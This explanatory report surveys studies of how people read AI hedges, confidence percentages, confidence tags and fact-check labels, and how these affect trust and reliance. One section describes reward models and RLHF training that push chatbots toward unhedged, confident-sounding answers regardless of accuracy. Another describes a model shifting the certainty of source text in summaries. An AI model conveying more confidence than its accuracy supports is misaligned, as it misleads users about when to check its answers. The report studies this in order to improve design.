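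As a group, people agreed on the order of the phrases, and the number they most often gave for each phrase rose with its strength. Earlier studies found the same pattern, along with considerable variation between individuals. Readers also differ in how they react to an AI's hedges. Steyvers and colleagues correlated participants' average ratings of the nine kinds of explanation, one pair of participants at a time. The mean correlation was about 0.55 for multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia, so two people reading the same wording often formed different impressions.

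"Possible" is an especially bad word for conveying probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz that covered 20 studies and 52 expressions. For most expressions, different groups of people gave similar averages. For "possible", people split between numbers near 0% and numbers near 50%, so few of them read the word as the overall average of about 37%.

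In the same human data, the average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, rather than the 100% expected if readers treated the words as exact opposites. Going by these averages, "this answer is unlikely to be wrong" conveys a probability of being right that is 15 percentage points higher than "this answer is likely to be right" does. People also translate negative words into numbers less precisely.

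Belem and colleagues note that people read the same phrase differently depending on how serious or common the event is, which is why they used neutral statements about strangers. Readers may therefore take a chatbot's "unlikely" to mean a different probability when the answer is about a delayed train than when it is about a drug's side effects.

Many AI answers contain more than one hedge, and readers tend to average them, according to a 1995 work by Budescu and Wallsten cited in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Duan and colleagues also compiled from the psychological literature the confidence values people assigned to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Very likely" scored about 0.85 and "I think" 0.63, so "I think it's very likely" would average roughly 0.74. If a model adds "I think" only to sound polite, readers may lower their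 estimate for no good reason.

### The numbers models attach to the same words

Readers can also misread a model's confidence because the model uses a word differently than they do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on each of 11 probability words ten times.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For words between these, the models' numbers tended to be higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Models also gave higher numbers than people to "likely" and "probable". The gap was larger for the negative words "unlikely" and "improbable", but only by about two points, and the statistical evidence for this increase was borderline.

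A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore think the risk is lower than the probability the model gives when asked what the word means. But it is doubtful that the model uses the word consistently with that probability in its answers, since Liu and Cohan found that different hedges went with similar levels of internal confidence.

Duan and colleagues also tested usage by searching for the set of values that best predicted whether the answers containing each phrase were correct. For GPT-4o, an older model, on a set of science questions, "almost certain" had a fitted value of 0.68, while people put it at 0.92. "Very likely" had a fitted value of 0.36, against 0.85 for people, and "likely" had a fitted value of zero. The researchers fitted the values on 300 questions from each set, so the value of a rare phrase may depend on a handful of answers, and the zero does not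 mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it says "likely".

In a broader comparison, they scored the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 using the confidence values people gave those phrases, then checked whether the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUC was 0.41, meaning that the answers that sounded more confident to people were more often wrong.

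A designer might try to avoid these mismatches by having the model turn an internal score into a word. Petridis and colleagues tested whether models can do this consistently. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate prompt what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the first by 4.5 points on average. For GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, the average difference was 26.8 points, worse than the average of about 25 that would come from answering 50 every time. So a large model could probably turn scores into words, but a small one might lose most of the information.

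Models can also change the strength of other people's hedges. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two short passages with the same structure and asked for a headline for each. Both passages said scientists believed something was "probable". In one, it was that human activities are the main driver of climate change, and in the other, it was the false claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. ChatGPT's climate headline used "Conclude", while its vaccine headline used "Suggests Possible Link".

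Neither of ChatGPT's headlines conveys what "probable" meant, though the second may well be the more responsible one. In the main experiment, seven of ten models matched phrases to numbers much as people do, but their numbers depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true. An AI summary may therefore express more or less certainty than the original text.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

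A hedge can present doubt as the system's own or as a fact about the subject. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether the wording makes a difference. Marketing research had found that people are more persuasive when they speak in the first person ("I feel like") than impersonally ("It feels like"), so first-person doubt might also do more to discourage people from accepting an answer.

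The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- One group had no AI.
- One saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, without hedges.
- One saw the same answers, half of them with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".
- One saw the same answers, half of them with impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

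Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike.

Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence of an effect for first-person hedges, but this doesn't establish that the two kinds of hedge differ, because one effect can be statistically significant when a slightly smaller one is not.

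Accuracy rose even though the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. With half of the answers wrong, people can only become more accurate if their agreement with wrong answers falls by more than their agreement with right ones. Participants must have told them apart some other way, most likely by using the links and other sources they could consult. This would also explain why hedges improved decisions here and not in the multiple-choice experiments, where participants had little information besides the model's output. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to less overreliance on wrong answers, although participants still followed some of them.

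Making a chatbot say "I'm not sure" carries a risk. It sounds more human and more open about its limits, and either impression could lead people to trust it more. Microsoft, which employed several of the researchers, recommends first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance in its design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them on a system's actual users.

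### Which phrases people act on

Asking people what number a phrase stands for does not show whether they would act on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this more directly by telling 25 people in the United States to imagine a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. Participants saw questions about obscure capital cities and only the start of Marvin's answers, such as "I think it's...". For each one, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Because the city's name was missing, they could judge the answer only by its wording.

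Most of the phrases came from answers that real models had written in 2023. The table shows a selection.

| Start of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm 100% certain it's | 96% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| Plain statements, such as "The answer is" | 86% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| It's very likely it's | 56% |
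| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm somewhat confident it's | 36% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

People relied on an answer with no expression of confidence almost as often as on one that began with "I'm sure". This result matters most because models write so many plain statements. Readers assume confidence even when an answer doesn't express it, so a false statement without a hedge will sound confident to most of them.

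Participants mostly agreed on how to read the phrases at the bottom of the table but disagreed about those in the middle. "I think it's" split them nearly in half, so a designer can't assume that it will lead people either to accept an answer or to check it. With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little. "Very likely" and "likely" differ by only three people, too few to conclude that "very likely" is weaker. "Likely" and "probable" differ by 11 people, which is harder to dismiss, even though the two words are close in meaning.

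Most of the weakest phrases also contained "maybe", so their low figures partly reflect that word. Each percentage is a share of people, not a probability. A figure of 68% for "it is likely" means that about two-thirds of people thought the phrase strong enough to act on when they could look the answer up instead. The share could be quite different if the search were tedious or the question serious.

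In a second experiment, participants saw complete answers and learned after each one whether it was correct. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up themselves. When Marvin used confident phrases only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, participants learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and decided correctly an average of 97% of the time over all 50 rounds. Zhou and colleagues gave another group five confidently worded wrong answers early in the game. That group decided correctly only 86% of the time in the rounds where the wording did match whether the answer was right.

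The game was easier than real use because real chatbots seldom tell people which answers were wrong, and their hedges match their errors less closely. But the results suggest that people would use accurate hedges well if they had the chance to learn what the hedges meant. Zhou and colleagues studied only English speakers in the United States. A later paper, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), extends the finding of overreliance to other languages.

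### How raters' preferences discourage hedging

Zhou and colleagues also looked into why models hedge so little, and found evidence that people rate hedged answers lower. They searched public datasets of preferred and rejected texts that developers had used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When the researchers compared texts in pairs, raters chose hedged text about 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text.

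Raters mildly disliked hedges and slightly preferred plain statements, but they didn't favour boasting. Hedging may not be the cause of all these small differences. Writers often know less when they hedge, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse answers.

A reward model trained on such data showed a clearer preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the start of an answer, again without the city. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. No answer was more correct than another, so accuracy cannot explain the difference.

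The researchers also compared older GPT and Llama models before and after training on human feedback. The earlier versions hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, and the later versions did the opposite. This fits the explanation, although developers change other things between versions.

If training rewards plain statements, it produces the style that most readers take for confidence. A chatbot could then become more convincing by dropping its hedges, even if its answers were no more accurate.

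It's less clear how much current models still behave like this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites Ulmer and colleagues' finding that models hedge little, but Biswas and Lin found uncertain language in most of Grok's replies. Both findings may be right, because a word search counts a long reply as uncertain if it contains a single "may", even if the sentence that answers the question has no hedge.

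### Warm and conversational answers

Tone can change how much people believe an answer even when the tone conveys nothing about certainty. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people agreed more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it had a warm tone, even though they had fact-checking tools available. Use of those tools depended largely on the person, as some participants always checked and others never did. Consulting additional AI sources was associated with higher accuracy.

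In *Chat but Verify* (2026), communication researchers Liao and Sundar describe a larger experiment that tested a conversational style together with ways of checking the answer. They randomly assigned 477 people to either a more conversational or a less conversational chatbot. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), a news release from Penn State, where the study originated, participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

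People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational reply makes people less likely to think of the chatbot this way, which removes one reason for caution. Unlike an emphatic phrase, a conversational style does not indicate how sure the chatbot is.

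The researchers also assigned participants to one of four verification options:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they had to click before going on

Nearly half of the participants who had the choice checked the answer. McVerry reports that trust fell only among participants who clicked a button. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical, which suggests that the general disclaimers AI products now use may not either.

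Results from the participants who chose to click are weak evidence that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Those who had to click make a fairer comparison because the researchers assigned them at random. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Testing whether a button like this helps people tell good health advice from bad would require correct answers as well.

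## How people read percentages and high or low confidence tags

A percentage looks more exact than "fairly sure", but readers disagree about what it is a percentage of, and some change their interpretation within a single conversation.

### What "85% confident" means to readers

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren, Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 in the United States in March 2025. All of them used AI weekly or daily. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects. One reply had a high-confidence marker and another had a low-confidence marker. In one design, these markers were "85%" and "30%".

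Participants agreed that they wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted the confidence number in at least four ways. The table's left column comes from the interviews, and the other columns are inferences about what each interpretation would imply.

| What the reader takes 85% to be | What would follow | What the reader would sensibly do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is correct | About 15 in every 100 answers marked 85% are wrong | Check when a mistake would be costly |
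| The share of the answer that is correct | A reply with 20 statements contains about three wrong ones | Look for the wrong statements |
| How closely the answer follows its source | The answer may repeat the source's mistakes | Find out whether the source is any good |
| Proof that the AI has already checked | The checking is done | Accept the answer |

One participant took a very confident answer to mean that the AI had already checked it, saying "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another used confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself", and said he would want 100% for a question about his own health. If both saw an answer about a drug labeled 85% confident, he would probably check it and she probably wouldn't.

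Several participants switched between interpretations during the interview, so a designer can't simply find out which definition each user holds. Augenstein and colleagues expect people who read "85% confident" as "already verified" to check answers less than people who read it as the chance of being correct. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and a sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is.

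The number may also have more than one meaning. A score from repeated sampling measures how consistent the model's answers are, which none of the four readings captures. Kumaran asked models for a number from 0 to 100 based on how likely the answer was to be correct, but his prompt also defined 70 as "moderately confident". A model could follow this prompt by estimating a probability or by choosing a point on a scale of feeling, and a reader couldn't tell which from the number.

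*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. It warns that displaying a value alone may not help people understand how it relates to the result, and recommends turning confidence into a suggested action where possible. For a drug answer, that could mean replacing "30%" with "Check this dose with a pharmacist". Many participants in the interviews also asked for sources, so that they could see why an answer had its score and judge it for themselves.

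### How far a percentage should move a reader

A reader who takes 85% as the chance that the answer is correct can adopt that figure if they have no opinion of their own. If they already have a view, they need to combine it with the 85%.

Take the question "Is the Loire longer than 1,000 km?" A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. The chatbot answers "Yes, 85%". Averaging the two figures would give 57.5%, but the better method is to convert both to odds and multiply them. If $h$ is the reader's own probability, $a$ is the AI's, and $p$ is the probability the reader should end up with,

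$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here the reader's odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and the AI's are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Their product is 2.43, which corresponds to a probability of 2.43/3.43, or about 71%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 claims are marked 85%, and 850 are true and 150 are false. If this reader doubts 30% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, they doubt 255 true claims and 105 false ones. So 255 of the 360 doubted claims, or 71%, are true.

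Multiplying odds also gives a sensible result when the reader and the AI agree. A reader who is 70% confident in an answer and sees the AI rate it at 85% should move to 93%, which is higher than either figure because two separate pieces of evidence support the same answer. Averaging would give 77.5%, which is lower than the AI's figure even though the reader's evidence also supports the answer.

The formula assumes that, before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim is as likely to be true as false. If true claims are more common, both figures already reflect this, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. In the experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 65.4% of the statements were true, which gives starting odds of 1.89. Dividing the product, 2.43, by 1.89 leaves odds of 1.28, so a reader at 30% who saw 85% in that experiment should have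 moved to only about 56%.

The reader's evidence and the AI's must also be independent once the truth is known, meaning that the reader and the AI don't tend to make the same mistakes. This fails if the reader once read the article that the model learned from, because the AI's agreement then adds little, or if the reader forms a view only after reading the chatbot's explanation. Even the views people formed without help were not fully independent of the AI's in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where the two had a correlation of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

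Calibration is the assumption most likely to fail. If only 60% of the answers marked 85% are correct, the reader who starts at 30% should move to 39% and still think the answer is probably wrong. A model's stated confidence may well be off by this much, since it tracks the model's willingness to stand by an answer more closely than it tracks correctness. The reader's own estimate can also be wrong. Statements that Agarwal and colleagues' participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they called definitely true were false 16% of the time.

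Few readers will do this arithmetic, but researchers can use it to judge whether people respond too much or too little to a confidence display.

### What people do with well-calibrated percentages

Agarwal and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. Beside each statement they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true. GPT-4o was a leading model at the time and had no internet access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match the share of statements that were true. They told participants that the figures were calibrated, tested whether participants had understood this, paid them for accuracy and showed them the right answer after each statement. Participants could also search the web.

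Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. They did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others, so the similar overall accuracy doesn't show that the percentages worked as intended. The table's figures for participants are estimates from a curve the researchers fitted to the results.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Participants' accuracy |
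|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added useful information when the AI was unsure, but they would have done better to follow the AI when it gave a probability below about 33% or above about 69%. They therefore responded too little to confident percentages, even though they knew them to be accurate.

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants judged some statements with the AI's percentage and some without it. The researchers could then estimate how people combined the percentage with their own information. People gave the AI's percentages roughly the right weight but gave too much weight to their own information. A reader who starts at 30% and sees 85% would thus tend to stop short of the ideal figure. These results don't fit the explanation that people stop short because they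 distrust the AI.

Designers can't correct people's overconfidence in themselves by telling them more about the AI's accuracy. But the cause of under-response may vary between tasks. In an earlier paper on medical diagnosis, Agarwal and others attributed the same kind of under-response to too little confidence in the AI.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Spending less time on high-confidence statements is sensible if the percentages are calibrated, but if they aren't, people are less likely to catch confident errors.

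Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether people needed exact percentages. They sorted the AI's figures into three groups, with cut-offs at 40% and 68%, and showed participants only the group's average (24%, 57% or 81%). They predicted 73.2% accuracy with this three-level display, 73.5% with exact percentages and 67.3% without any AI information. In the second experiment, accuracy for every version came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. People did significantly worse without the AI's help, but there was no detectable difference between the three-level and exact displays.

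A tag with three levels could therefore be nearly as useful as a percentage. But participants saw each level as a number, so they knew how often statements at that level were true, which a tag like "high confidence" doesn't show.

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, even the best division of work between people and the AI would be barely more accurate on this task than the AI alone.

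### What chatbot users say they want

In May 2025, Augenstein and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. They asked how important it would be to know when the chatbot was not confident. Of the respondents, 79% considered this important for health, 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial decisions, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for role-playing and games.

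Most respondents had reason to want such a warning, since 81% said a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days. Only 10.1% thought chatbots provided "very much" of the information they needed to judge whether a response was trustworthy.

Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online, reviewed the sources the AI provided or looked at what others had said. Nearly everyone reported some checking; 39 respondents said they never checked, and 14 said they always did. These figures are self-reported, and people may well overstate how often they check.

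The results are compatible if people want a confidence display mainly as a warning and prefer outside evidence when they decide to check. People may also not think to ask, since the main products don't show a confidence score. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

### An experiment with 5,151 people

The largest test of these displays on chatbot users took place in June 2025. Augenstein and colleagues showed each of 5,151 adults in the United States a single screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. Participants again used AI at least monthly. The researchers assigned them at random to one of six versions:

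| Version | What appeared with a high-confidence answer | What appeared with a low-confidence answer |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing | Nothing |
| Confidence label | A "high" label and a "Learn more" link | A "low" label and a "Learn more" link |
| Confidence bubble | The same level in a more prominent chat bubble | The same level in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
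| Source label | Source icons, with no confidence level | Source icons, with no confidence level |
| Sources and confidence language | Source icons and a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" | Source icons and advice to double-check |

The answer was about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and was either right or wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight. The wrong mathematics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, which gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, four times the correct figure. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood-pressure drug instead of the correct 100 mg.

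Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. They then used five-point scales to rate the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot, their overall impression of it and whether it gave enough information to judge the answer. On the next screen, the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct and asked about trust and overall impression again.

#### High against low confidence

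People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. These averages include both right and wrong answers from the four versions that expressed a level of confidence. The difference is statistically clear but small, at about 0.16 standard deviations.

Whether an answer was correct affected people's accuracy ratings about as little as the confidence display did. In the same analysis, correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones, rated by different people, averaged 3.62.

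The ratings can't be compared with the ideal update because the scale measured how much of an answer was right, not how likely it was to be right. It ran from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate", with "partially accurate" in the middle. The wrong gardening answer, for example, gave a correct temperature range, so "partially accurate" was a fair description of it. Although a gap of 0.15 points seems very small when one of the displays changed from 85% to 30%, it therefore doesn't show that people updated too little.

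The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the type of display or the topic. They suggest that displays may work less well for medical answers, where people say they need them most. There is stronger evidence that people generally rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening and mathematics answers.

#### Displays compared with no indicator

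The type of display made little difference. Perceived accuracy varied somewhat among the six versions in an overall test, but no two versions differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Trust was higher with the confidence label and the source label than with the percentage, but no indicator significantly changed trust compared with having none.

This comparison may hide real effects because it averages the high- and low-confidence versions of each display. If "high" raised trust and "low" reduced it by the same amount, average trust would be the same as in the version without an indicator.

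*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined low and high confidence scores separately in a study of AI assistance for breast cancer diagnosis. Compared with no score, a low score significantly reduced trust, by 0.163 points, while a high score raised it by 0.103 points, which was not significant. Low scores may affect trust more than high ones, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

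#### After the correct answer

Once participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, the differences between the displays disappeared and correctness mattered most. Average trust rose by 0.45 points after correct answers and fell by 1.42 points after incorrect ones. Willingness to use the chatbot also depended almost entirely on correctness, averaging 3.58 out of 5 after a correct answer and 1.76 after an incorrect one.

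Confidence displays may still be useful. Readers no longer need an estimate of whether an answer is correct once they know, but most people who ask a chatbot a question are never told whether the answer was right, so they may act on their first impression.

Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points), with right and wrong answers combined. The effect of confidence on trust also depended on whether the answer was right, and Augenstein and colleagues conclude that confident errors were especially damaging. In interviews, participants found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while one said that a confident error would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI.

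The researchers suggest that displays should err on the side of caution. Their evidence for this is limited, partly because they compare confident errors with correct answers shown at low confidence. Errors reduced trust and correct answers raised it whatever confidence was shown, so much of the difference comes from whether the answer was correct. People who saw high confidence also started with more trust. If they ended at the same level as everyone else, their trust would have fallen further even without an extra penalty for misplaced confidence.

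#### What a single screenshot can show

Participants made no decision based on the answer and had nothing to gain from judging it correctly. They couldn't click on the sources or on "Learn more", and each saw only one display, so they couldn't learn how often answers marked 85% were right. They also had no other answer to compare it with, and people often find a number easier to judge when they can see another beside it.

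Studies in which people see more than one confidence level tend to report larger effects. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people compared two AI systems with different stated percentages and trusted the one with the higher percentages more. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, calculated from each person's change in trust between the two systems.

Some of this increase comes from the statistical method. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people saw advice from an AI at both high and low certainty, and rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. The AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the relevant variation in these ratings, compared with 0.7% for perceived accuracy in Augenstein and colleagues' experiment. But the average ratings were about 5.88 and 5.63, a difference of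 4% of the scale, and the averages in Augenstein and colleagues' experiment, 3.77 and 3.62, also differ by about 4% of their scale. Comparing each person with themselves removes the differences between people from the calculation, so a shift of similar size accounts for a much larger share of the remaining variation.

Even a small shift in belief could matter if people act on it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Cabitza reports that well-calibrated confidence scores improved decisions in a study of 184 people solving logic puzzles. But in their review of earlier attempts to match people's trust to an AI's reliability, Villavicencio and colleagues note that success depends on various factors and is not guaranteed.

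### Numbers compared with words

Most of the people Augenstein and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Some said a tag was enough for a simple question, but they would want a percentage for a complicated or important one. In the experiment, though, percentages received the lowest trust ratings. Perhaps "85%" reminds people of the 15% chance of error, while "high confidence" does not, but nobody tested this. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault, since half the answers were designed to be wrong.

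*Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) compared percentages with phrases that have the same meaning. In the study, 200 people in the United Kingdom each received five lottery tickets. A winning ticket paid 200 pence and a losing one paid nothing. For each ticket, 51 participants saw the chance of winning as a percentage, while the other 149 saw one of five phrases that the UN's climate panel uses in its reports.

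Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A random offer then determined whether the ticket sold, and participants received the offer rather than their own price. This gave them a reason to name their true minimum.

| Chance of winning | Phrase | Average payout | Price after seeing the number | Price after seeing the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2p | 75p | 76p |
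| 25% | Unlikely | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | Likely | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | Virtually certain | 198p | 173p | 163p |

People who saw a phrase valued most of the tickets less than people who saw a number. Misunderstanding might explain this, because participants' readings of "likely" ranged from 25% to 100%, with an average of 69%. To test this, Bodenberger and Thommes looked only at people who had read the phrase roughly as intended, and matched them by age and gender with people who had seen the number. The phrase still lowered the price by about 14 pence at 50% and by 23 pence at 75%, both statistically significant. The differences for the other three tickets were not statistically significant.

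Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known risk to an unknown one. Someone who correctly guesses that "likely" means 75% still doesn't know the guess is correct, so they value the ticket less. Adding a glossary might not remove the difference between words and numbers, then, unless people trusted it enough to treat the phrase as a number.

They conclude that managers should use numbers, but participants' asking prices only partly support this. The number brought prices closer to the average payout at 75%, but the phrase did so at 50%, where both groups asked for too much. Lotteries also differ from chatbot answers because participants had no knowledge of their own to combine with the stated chance and no reason to question its accuracy.

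If people treat AI answers the same way, they would be less willing to act on an answer marked "likely to be correct" than on one marked "75%". Augenstein and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, since people trusted labels more than percentages. But they asked people for ratings and averaged those for "high" and "low" together, while Bodenberger and Thommes measured what people did at each level. Neither experiment shows whether a "high confidence" tag or "85%" leads to better decisions about a chatbot's answer.

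Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025), in *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key*, gave 441 people recommendations from a classification algorithm to help them make decisions. Some participants saw how certain the algorithm was as a number, some saw a verbal explanation of the recommendation (not a confidence phrase), and some saw both.

The numbers helped people notice uncertainty and errors, but people relied on the advice far less than the stated certainty would suggest. This fits the under-response Agarwal and colleagues found. It may understate the problem, because people with no knowledge of their own do best to follow an answer shown with 85% confidence every time, while people with relevant knowledge may have good reasons to reject some advice.

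Verbal explanations made people rely more on the AI and raised the risk that they would follow wrong advice. Combining the explanations with numbers increased reliance further but also, in the researchers' words, amplified "blind trust in AI". Designers therefore can't assume that adding a percentage to a fluent explanation will make readers more careful.

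## Truth labels and warnings: what fact-check experiments found and what applies to AI answers

Few readers will wonder what a "false" label means, though they disagree about what "85%" measures. A truth label gives a verdict, so if an answer marked "verified" turns out to be false, the checker made a mistake. A false answer marked 85% doesn't show that the percentage was wrong, because even a well-calibrated display will give that score to some false answers.

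Confidence values usually come from the model that wrote the answer, while verdicts come from a separate checker, who may be a journalist, a group of users or another AI. Ideally, the checker has compared the claim with outside evidence. Most checkers use only two or three verdicts, so a claim that was hard to judge can get the same "false" as an obvious hoax. Readers have to trust the checker, and they rarely see how often that checker is right.

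Most experiments on truth labels used news headlines, and many took place before chatbots were common. Researchers have now tested some of the findings directly on AI answers, but applying the others to AI is still an inference.

### Labels that mark content as AI-made

The label "AI-generated" describes how something was made, not whether it is true, but people treat it partly as a verdict on truth. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States 24 social media posts, each with a claim and an image. Half the claims were true and half the images were AI-generated, in every combination. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

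When a false claim had an AI-generated image, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% of the time if it didn't. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more willing to believe false claims with unlabeled photographs. To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers used a statistic called sensitivity:

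$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims that a person believes, $F$ is the share of false claims they believe, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A sensitivity of 0 means the person can't tell true claims from false ones. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small loss that only just reached statistical significance.

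The results for text are mixed. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label lowered belief in headlines, even true or human-written ones, because people assumed AI had produced the whole story. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and Yang in which AI labels on articles had no significant effect on perceived accuracy.

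Some of Altay and Gilardi's headlines were written by ChatGPT, so researchers have tested "AI-generated" labels on AI-written text, but not on answers people requested from a chatbot. The label would be of little use in a chatbot, since every answer would have it.

### How much a "false" label lowers belief

Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed earlier research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that warnings shown with a false claim reduce both belief in it and its spread. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 of their own experiments on 14,133 people in the United States. Participants saw a mix of true and false news posts, and the researchers randomly chose who would see fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones. Ten experiments asked whether the headlines were accurate,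 and 11 asked whether people would share them.

The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, both in relative terms. If 30 out of 100 people would believe a false headline without a warning, about 22 would still believe it with one.

The wording of the label matters too. In December 2016 Facebook began marking some stories as "Disputed", which may suggest the company itself is undecided. In May 2017 Clayton, Blair and colleagues compared this tag with a blunter one, "Rated false" (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021). Both tags cited the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. The 2,561 people in the main comparison saw six false and three true political headlines.

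Participants rated false headlines as somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time when the headlines had no tag, 19% with a "Disputed" tag, and 16% with a "Rated false" tag. The difference between the two tags was small but statistically significant on the four-point rating scale.

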